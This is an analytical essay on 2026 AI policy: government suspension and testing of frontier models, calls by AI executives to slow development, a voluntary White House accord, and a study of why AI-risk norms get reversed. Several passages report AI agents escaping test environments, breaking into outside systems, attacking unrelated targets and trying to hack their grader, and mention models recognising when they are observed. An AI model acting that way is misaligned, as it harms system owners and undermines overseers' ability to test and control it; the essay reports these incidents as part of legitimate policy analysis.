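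According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It warned that applying the standard used for Fable 5 to everyone would essentially halt new launches.

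The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also diverted harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic accepted conditions set by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) says it was unclear what the company had changed to keep foreign nationals from using the model.

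Before GPT-5.6 launched, the White House offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser asked OpenAI to limit the model's release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. CAISI staff examined the model while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July.

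The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls these interventions a stark contradiction of the order's promise not to create licences. The legal position is less clear, because under the clause nothing in "this section" of the order authorises compulsory licensing, and the government used a separate power, export controls, against Anthropic. The request to OpenAI was formally voluntary, but it came less than two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's best model, so OpenAI had good reason to agree.

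The June directive may have been retaliation for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, but nobody outside the government can check its reasoning, because the letter to Anthropic didn't explain the security concern in detail. The Center for American Progress raises the quarrel but allows that another administration might have taken the same action. The treatment of OpenAI, which had signed a contract with the Pentagon, also suggests that officials were worried about more than one company.

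### The framework nobody has published

The administration finished its voluntary framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and briefed companies the next day. It did not let people at the briefing scan or photograph the document. Outsiders know about the framework mainly from anonymous accounts.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. It excludes open models and explicitly says it does not restrict them after release. During the 30-day review, developers must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log everyone who does. Officials from several agencies take part, and they encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models, which makes the tests more realistic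 but leaves less time to fix any problems found.

The framework's most obvious gap is that it leaves out open models, whose safeguards users can remove. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told companies they were considering extending it to open models. The framework also has no process for telling the public about harm that models cause before their release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The July break-in at Hugging Face was an example of such harm.

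The government has not named the companies taking part. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were at the August briefing, and Nvidia staff attended the meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Attending doesn't mean a company is taking part, though Anthropic had already promised in June to submit its models. Semafor reported industry worries that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

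According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the framework was still secret on 13 October. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and said that "secret, voluntary rules" couldn't govern the most important technology in the world (Fortune, 2026). There is a case for hiding the tests, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass them. The case seems much weaker for hiding the definition of a covered model, the length of the review or a company's right to challenge a decision.

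### Why the administration changed course

The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) called the order a notable departure for an administration that had consistently resisted limits on AI. The best explanation is that Mythos changed how officials saw the risk. They could worry about the threat hacking poses to government systems, banks, hospitals and power companies without accepting any theory about future superintelligence. The June order presents testing as a way to strengthen American cyber defences, which fits the narrower remit the administration had given CAISI in 2025.

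The repeal of Biden's order had also left CAISI and its agreements with companies in place, so officials who wanted to test models in 2026 could build on them. Tech Policy Press noted in May that CAISI was reportedly forming a group for classified tests, even though Trump had just refused to sign the new order.

Politics and competition with China created pressure both for and against government review. Sacks argued that reviews would slow American companies, but the risk of foreigners misusing an American model gave the government a reason to control access. Bannon's letter showed that many of Trump's supporters distrusted the technology companies more than they disliked regulation. These pressures had changed little since the winter, so Mythos explains the timing better.

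### A new norm or the old one under another name

Britain and the United States had largely established government access and testing in 2024, but the expectation that developers wait for the results was new in practice. In June 2026, OpenAI held back a finished model until officials agreed to a wider release.

The norm changed in substance, becoming weaker in some ways and stronger in others. Unlike Biden's reporting duty, Trump's scheme is voluntary, uses a secret threshold and requires agencies to measure only hacking ability. But his administration has delayed one model and forced two others offline. The government is now more likely to interfere with a launch than it was in 2024, and companies have less idea what will cause it to.

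Critics on the right have objected to this as strongly as those on the left. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had in effect set up involuntary licensing, and cited both June interventions. That description is accurate about the government's power but makes the system sound more orderly than it is. A normal licence has published conditions and a way to appeal, and neither company had those in June. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without an agreed process the government would improvise under pressure, and it did so within three weeks.

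The date of adoption is uncertain, because the government hasn't said who joined. By the end of June, less than three months after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI had each accepted government review of a major launch. OpenAI may have become more willing after seeing what happened to Anthropic, which would be a small cascade. But the same officials were pressing both companies, which alone could explain why both complied.

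## September to December 2026: Calls to slow down and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon agreed, although neither Altman nor Amodei had signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. President Trump rejected the idea. On 29 September he and six companies signed an accord that promised audits but set no limit on the speed of AI development. By early December OpenAI had released a successor to a model it had held back in September, while Anthropic had postponed training its next model until January.

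### How the idea reached the companies

Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had entered other organisations' systems without permission. Many of the agents were being tested and had got out of the test environment. The July break-in at Hugging Face caused the most alarm. It did little economic damage, but OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them.

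Late that month, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They didn't yet ask anyone to slow down, which probably made the letter easier to sign.

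On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". His posts about it had drawn 173 million views by 25 September, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, then publicly put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at 10%. Amodei's essay came out on 12 September. By the following Monday the leaders of other large AI companies had joined the call for a slowdown, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

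This looks like a cascade. Amodei took his slogan from the employees' letter and linked to it, which is some direct evidence of imitation. In Granovetter's terms, an executive with a high threshold could now see that a thousand people in the industry had spoken first. But everyone was also reacting to the same incidents, so part of the change would probably have happened without imitation.

### What Amodei, Altman and Musk asked for

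In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing course. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. He thought this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

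He proposed three steps:

- *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives outsiders, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require it of the others.
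- *Coordination among democracies.* Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this was legally difficult and would need government support.
- *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

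Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Musk replied, "Dario is right." Altman also agreed, then explained that by pacing "we do not mean 'stopping'" and that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*).

Unlike the 2023 letter, none of the three said how much slower or for how long. A company can claim to be pacing itself at almost any speed, because nobody knows how fast it would have gone otherwise. Only the promise about evaluators was specific enough for others to tell if it was broken.

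Amodei also explained why he hadn't supported a pause in 2023. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He thought an extra year or two would be valuable now, because researchers can study what goes wrong in current models. This argument is reasonable, and it is consistent with Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause alone, since in both cases the company wanted its competitors to slow down too.

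Some people inside the industry thought the proposal was too weak. Dan Selsam, who works on capabilities at OpenAI, warned that models increasingly recognise when someone is watching them, so researchers are losing the ability to test how they behave unobserved. If he is right, extra time for testing will help less than Amodei hopes.

### OpenAI stops training and holds back a model

OpenAI made the first sacrifice in the week before 28 September, when it paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

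On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was also withholding a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI was worried about what the model itself might do, whereas its concern with GPT-2 had been misuse by other people.

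OpenAI's conduct the next day was less consistent. At its annual developer conference, it presented products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a new personal assistant. Midway through Altman's speech, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman said OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Basu (2026) describes these events in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

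Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra required OpenAI to give something up, unlike publishing an essay or a post. But OpenAI announced the decision one day before the industry's leaders were due at the White House, when it had an obvious interest in looking careful. It could have been motivated both by concern about risk and by concern for its image.

### Trump's objection and the argument about China

Trump rejected a slowdown within days. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins", though he accepted that the country could have "guardrails". On social media, he described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said pleased only China, and called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

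The most serious objection is about China. Amodei, who also wants to keep restricting exports to China, estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American companies took the extra year or two that he wants, they would lose that lead, unless slowing down also slowed China. Lifland and colleagues think it would, because Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and could steal American methods, so a slower American frontier would leave them less to copy. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much Chinese progress depends on copying, and outsiders know little about that.

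Others in Trump's circle responded differently. David Sacks, who advises the president on AI, told Amodei and Altman to slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He wrote that if they demanded regulation first, people would know that the warnings were a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop". Vice President JD Vance said that "if you're building Frankenstein, number one, you should stop".

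Sacks had a point, because no law forced these companies to train their next models. But his answer fails if each company would slow down only after others had, because then none would go first. Granovetter's crowd has the same problem when it has no instigator. A law or an enforceable agreement could solve this by getting all the companies to slow down at once, but they couldn't arrange that without the government. OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's later delay still showed that a company could do something alone.

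### The campaign against AI safety groups

Amodei's critics quickly began attacking the organisations that study or warn about AI's risks. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 Twitter posts, and sorted them into nine lines of attack. Some posts applied the label "doomer cult" to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Others tied AI safety to the "woke left" or criticised METR. All nine lines of attack had existed for a long time, but each became much more common just after Coxon resigned.

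Much of the promotion came from accounts connected to the industry or the administration. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future, a super PAC that the firm helps fund and that can spend unlimited sums on elections. The White House also shared a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". But Johnston also found active critics with no known links to the industry, and a few on the left who dismissed the fears as hype.

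The sharp rise after 8 September is good evidence that the posts were a response to the warnings. It is weaker evidence of central coordination, since the warnings had just given people who already disliked AI regulation a reason to say so. Johnston also chose accounts because they were spreading these arguments, so his data can't show what share of all scepticism the industry paid for. He concedes that well-funded groups promote the warnings too.

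Political spending was less one-sided than the posts. Leading the Future had started in 2025 with more than $100 million, some of it from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) says that by October 2026 the group had spent $28.4 million and reported no new donations for the previous quarter, and that Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million gift after OpenAI employees objected. The group had spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Bores lost, but to a Democrat who later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. On the other side, an Anthropic-backed group gave another $3 million to support Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two AI safety bills.

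### Do the warnings serve the companies?

In the autumn, critics again accused Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture. In Reason, a libertarian magazine, Matthew Petti argued that the safety movement would leave AI in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly" and deprive the public of the technology it needs for defence.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long written about AI risk, replied in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that people outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. He also argues that frightening the public would be an incredibly stupid way to sell a product. He points out that Coxon and others gave up valuable shares when they left to raise the alarm, and that Amodei was debating the dangers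 of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

Alexander's evidence makes it hard to believe that executives invented the fear, though the survey is less conclusive than it looks because researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. His three arguments also don't answer a more modest criticism, that someone can sincerely fear a technology while favouring rules that suit his company. Karpf (2026) makes this criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. Karpf therefore doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

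### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Twelve days after Karpf's article, the president endorsed self-policing. Six people signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September: Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The text fills a single page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

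1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company acts on them.

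The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord leaves room for later laws but creates no legal duty or penalty and appoints nobody to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Amodei told reporters that the accord was "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

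| | Commitments of July 2023 | Accord of September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Models | More powerful than any then available | Frontier models, in training and in use |
| Main promise | Test for dangerous abilities, with help from outsiders | Monitor abilities and behaviour continuously |
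| Who checks the company | No specific body | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Information | Publish what models can and can't do, share information about risks | Report to the board, meet other companies regularly |
| Other subjects | Theft of weights, labels for AI-generated content, risks to society | Models that hack or enter systems unintentionally |
| What would follow | An executive order and legislation | Perhaps laws, at some later date |
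| Penalty | None | None |

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by assigning particular people inside each company to find failures and get them fixed. It also covers training, when several of the summer's incidents could have been caught earlier. But a company can follow all four layers without telling the public anything. Wang and colleagues could score the 2023 promises from published documents, but scoring compliance with the accord that way would be much harder.

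In 2023 the companies expected binding rules to follow, but in 2026 they signed the accord with a president who opposed such rules and offered it instead. A company that ignores the accord therefore has less to fear from regulators than it did in 2023, at least until 2029.

The accord doesn't mention pace. Its outside auditor resembles Amodei's embedded evaluator, so he got a voluntary version of his first step, but nothing in the four layers limits how fast a company develops its models. The call to slow down had started the discussion, but not everyone would have signed an agreement that included it.

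### The new name, the Force and Warner's bill

On the same day, Trump signed the order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, and he asked Congress to put the new term into law. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the change as part of an effort to calm public opposition to AI and data centres. Huang now calls data centres "super intelligence factories". Some companies plan to use the new term with the president and federal agencies but don't expect it to spread further. In a YouGov poll that week, 53% of people preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

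The administration did some work on risk. By mid-October a new government group, the Super Intelligence Force, had held its first meeting. It commissioned a report on the dangers AI poses in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up ways to report incidents. Incident reports could partly replace the information the government lost when Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement, though they would come after something had gone wrong.

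Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a law providing for access to new models 45 days before their release, compared with the voluntary review of up to 30 days under Executive Order 14409. Opponents blocked the bill the same day.

### What voters thought

The public was on the side of slowing down. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls:

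| Poll, 2026 | What it asked | Result | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News, 23–26 January | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | Should US companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 12% stop, 43% slow down | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Should companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down | Not published | Not published |
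| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Is AI developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast | 76% | 54% |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | 71% too quickly | 82% | 59% |

The wording clearly mattered. Quinnipiac found 22 percentage points more support for stopping or slowing AI than CBS had a week earlier, and the most obvious difference is that Quinnipiac mentioned safety. In Fox's January poll, months before the incidents and Amodei's essay, a majority already thought AI was moving too fast, though the question was about the use of AI and not its development.

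Not all voters accepted Trump's argument about China. In a poll that Hashim and colleagues cite, 60% of the electorate wanted to slow down to make AI safe "even if that means China gets ahead of us". But in another poll, AI ranked only 22nd among voters' most important issues, roughly level with crime. A politician could therefore oppose the majority on AI without losing many votes.

Some candidates nevertheless moved towards restricting AI. In Michigan's Senate race, the Republican, Mike Rogers, said that "we must slow down development of AI", and the Democrat, Abdul El-Sayed, called for a ban on superintelligent AI. After the elections of 3 November, Democrats are due to take control of both houses of Congress in January, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). The party had campaigned mainly on the cost of living, so the result doesn't show that AI decided the elections.

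Local votes give clearer evidence. By CNBC's count, which Political Wire reported, voters in ten states voted on 41 measures to restrict data centres and sided against the industry on nearly all of them. These voters were willing to slow the industry down, but their reasons had little to do with losing control of AI. Opponents complained mostly about electricity bills, water and pollution.

### What was left by December

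OpenAI's restraint over releases was brief. By early December it had released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public, less than ten weeks after holding back GPT-6.1. The company had strengthened its monitoring in the meantime. METR reported in October that when outside testing of OpenAI's systems began in the summer, the company had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI said that month that it now monitored all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This was a real safeguard of the kind OpenAI had promised, but the company alone decided when it had done enough.

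Anthropic went further in November. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its security and safety work wasn't good enough by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company had also paused general releases of new frontier models, moved staff to security and fixed over 18,000 security problems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

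Nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause unilaterally, Anthropic had unilaterally delayed training. A company can evidently do what it promised after abandoning the commitment, and could just as well break a commitment it still holds. But without the promise, outsiders have no rule to cite if Anthropic doesn't delay training next time.

The company also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. He said Anthropic might lengthen its wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately working on its successor. The gap between the two figures roughly indicates how much caution the company thinks it can exercise on its own. Investors didn't immediately react badly. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

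The best evidence on the accord concerns outside evaluation. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and in November METR reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. But Anthropic had promised the evaluation before it signed the accord. The accord doesn't assign anyone to check whether the six companies have set up the internal teams and board committees, so outsiders depend on what each company chooses to reveal.

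In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now calls for a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. He still thinks that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Under his proposal, states could mostly go further than the federal law, and complying with it wouldn't protect a company from being sued for harm.

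In the meantime, Amodei relies on competition to spread good practice. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is a plausible mechanism for a cascade, and it takes little effort. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the proposals on state laws and liability but objects to the strategy behind them. He argues that because a company has the most influence when it leads, Anthropic keeps racing to set an example, and its rivals copy the racing too.

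Talks with China have produced little that anyone can check. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. The reporting channel could help in an emergency, but neither government has agreed to slow AI development.

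Campaigners have also turned to the courts. On 12 November Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings. The case is unlikely to reach a final ruling until well into 2027. It may affect behaviour sooner, because company lawyers now have a reason to advise executives not to say publicly how dangerous they think their products are.

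## Which features of a norm go with its reversal

Since 2019, companies, governments and conference organisers have adopted at least nine norms about AI risk whose histories can be dated. They have reversed seven, each within two years of its adoption. The other two are secrecy about training, which has lasted since 2023, and the call to slow down, which is only three months old. Political scientists have studied why executive orders, government agencies, reforms and international norms last or disappear, and their findings help show which features of the AI norms matter.

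### Nine norms compared

The table uses the definitions of proposal, adoption and reversal given at the start, plus four rules for unclear cases:

- A legal duty counts as adopted once companies have to comply with it.
- The first reversal is the earliest occasion on which a leading company or government dropped, narrowed or renamed the norm, even if others kept it.
- A norm that nobody has reversed gets its age on 5 December 2026.
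- A package of promises, such as the White House commitments of July 2023, has no row of its own, because its parts have separate histories.

A question mark means that another reasonable reading of the evidence would change the number.

| Norm | Months from proposal to adoption | Months from adoption to first reversal | Kind of reversal | Did it return? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staged release | 3 (?) | 12 (?) | Abandonment | In April 2026, as restricted access |
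| Impact statements at NeurIPS | About 24 | About 12 | Weakening | No |
| Secrecy about training | 2 (?) | None in 43 | None | Never left |
| Company safety frameworks | 8 | 5 (?) | Weakening | Partly, through state laws from 2026 |
| Promise to pause if safeguards fall behind | 8 | 21 (?) | Abandonment, by Anthropic | Anthropic delayed training in November 2026, without a promise |
| Reporting large training runs to the US government | 3 | 12 | Abandonment | No |
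| National safety institutes | 7 | 9 | Renaming | The work never stopped |
| Government testing before release | 10 (?) | 9 (?) | Weakening | In June 2026, in a stronger form |
| Slowing down frontier development | 42 (?) | None in 3 | None | Too early |

Staged release lasted 12 months, until OpenAI launched GPT-3 in June 2020 without a series of downloadable versions. But the Grover team stopped waiting for OpenAI in September 2019, and counting to that date gives about four months. The five months for safety frameworks run to Anthropic's changes of October 2024, some of which look like corrections. Counting to OpenAI's clause about rivals instead gives 11 months. The promise to pause lasted 21 months if counted from the Seoul summit, where 16 companies promised something similar, and 29 months if counted from Anthropic's own first policy.

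Nobody publicly asked laboratories to keep their training secret, so that count starts with the GPT-4 report of March 2023. Starting from OpenAI's charter, which predicted less publishing, would make it 61 months. The slowdown took 42 months counting from the open letter of 2023, but only two counting from the employees' letter of July 2026. Government testing is the most doubtful row, because the agreements with companies stayed in use throughout. The reversal in that row is the narrower remit that the American institute received in June 2025.

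Among the seven reversed norms, the median time from adoption to reversal is 12 months. Measuring norms differently would give a different result. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) notes that scholars judge norms by their legal form, by compliance or by how far actors agree on them, and have often reached competing conclusions.

### How many people must agree to undo it

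A norm should last longer if more people have to agree to undo it, because each of them can refuse. An executive order has little of this protection, yet presidents leave many orders alone. *Between Two Fires*, a study of how presidents change executive orders, found that presidents later altered half of those issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders counted in more than one category.

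Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, examined the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis, which estimates how long things last and what makes them end sooner. The results supported her theory that how long an order lasts depends on both its own fixed features and the later political climate. *Between Two Fires* found that presidents changed fewer orders when they faced a hostile or united Congress, or when the public disapproved of them. Both effects were strongest for large changes such as outright revocations.

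Biden's reporting duty had little of this protection, because Trump took office with his own party in control of both houses of Congress. The NeurIPS organisers could soften their conference's requirement on their own, and Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without any other company's consent. Laws have lasted better so far. No legislature has repealed California's framework law or the EU duties that depend on training computation, although the first has applied for only 11 months and the second for 16.

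The AI Diffusion Rule fits less well, because its text stayed on the books although companies never began most of what it required. The political scientist Eric Patashnik describes a similar process in *Reforms at Risk*, a book about what happens to reforms after they pass. According to *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008), Patashnik calls it "smothering", in which a reform remains law while newer policies destroy its spirit. A count of repeals alone would miss both the AI Diffusion Rule and smothered reforms.

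Secrecy about training is even harder to explain this way. Any laboratory could publish its methods without asking anyone, yet this norm has lasted longer than any other in the table. Although the number of people who must agree is a good predictor of how hard a formal repeal will be, it doesn't reliably predict whether anyone will want to change their conduct.

### Whether one defector defeats it

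Some norms, such as withholding a dangerous model, work only if everybody follows them, so one developer's departure can lead others to leave too, as in Granovetter's reverse bandwagon. The norm of staged release reversed this way after the Brown students and Salesforce published their models. Anthropic used the same reasoning when it dropped its promise to pause, and OpenAI's framework explicitly allows the company to relax its commitments for this reason.

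A norm that still works when somebody defects should be less likely to be reversed, and mostly has been. OpenAI's methods would stay secret if Meta explained how it trained a model, for example, and other governments could go on testing if one closed its safety institute. The exception is the reporting duty, which a president repealed. It could have survived some defection, because the government would still have had the other companies' reports if one had failed to report.

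The same feature also affects whether a norm can come back. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so a failure of restraint is permanent for that model. But developers can still choose to restrict the next one. GPT-2 had been public for more than six years when Anthropic restricted Mythos, and that did not make restricting Mythos pointless. This makes restraint over releases easier to revive than most norms that depend on everyone's cooperation.

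### Whether it costs or serves the companies

Most norms about AI risk impose costs on a few companies while everybody else shares the benefits. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that such policies are likely to run into trouble. He said it is hard to build a broad coalition around public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease, even if they do a lot of good. Safety tests have the same problem, because nobody sees the accidents they prevent.

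*Reforms at Risk* follows six American reforms that served the general public, often against the wishes of powerful interests. The reforms that lasted changed who had money and influence. Kelman, who helped lead one of the six, describes how airline deregulation eliminated the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had defended the old system. Deregulation also bankrupted the airlines that had benefited most from regulation and brought in new ones that invested in routes suited to the new rules. As a result, few people had both a reason to restore regulation and the power to do it.

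Congress passed a reform of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, in 1988 and repealed it 16 months later. *Sustaining Health Care Reform*, from the IBM Center for The Business of Government, explains that older people protested having to pay premiums immediately for future benefits.

Secrecy about training is the only norm in the table that clearly benefits the companies it binds, and it has lasted twice as long as any other. That supports Patashnik's account, but it is a single case. Cost alone does not explain which norms are reversed. The reporting duty disappeared even though it cost companies very little, while safety frameworks, which cost far more in staff and testing, survive in a weaker form. A norm's cost to companies probably matters most when the companies themselves decide whether to keep it.

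Patashnik also found that policies last longer when they lead people to make investments that are hard to reverse. Safety frameworks may be starting to do this. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, which will give auditors a reason to defend the law. *Persistent unilateral action* applies similar reasoning to presidential orders, which can last if they strengthen a group that will later support them. Biden's reporting duty, with its confidential reports, created no such group.

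Public support protects a norm from reversal less than organised support does. Patashnik says that polls taken when a law passes do not very reliably predict how long it will last, and he gives more weight to interest groups. The large majorities who told pollsters in 2026 that AI was moving too fast are therefore only modest evidence that a slowdown would last.

### Whether it belongs to one party

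A new government inherits programmes it would never have created. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) tested whether such changes of government put agencies at risk, using 426 US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. Congress and presidents had terminated 251 of them, or 59% (the paper prints 62%), by the end of that period. Lewis found that political turnover was one of the main causes, because it lets opponents who failed to prevent an agency's creation terminate it later.

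Federal programmes follow a similar pattern. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) argue in *After Enactment* that Congress is most likely to transform, cut or kill a programme when its partisan makeup differs substantially from that of the Congress that created the programme. In related work, two of them studied all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003, and found that cuts, alterations and terminations were more frequent when control of Congress switched parties (UChicago News, *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*).

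Good performance may do little to prevent reversal. *The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, followed British executive agencies from 1989 to 2012. Ministers tended to terminate agencies that previous ministers had created, especially when those agencies got a lot of media attention. An agency's performance against its targets made no clear difference to its risk of termination, and replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced.

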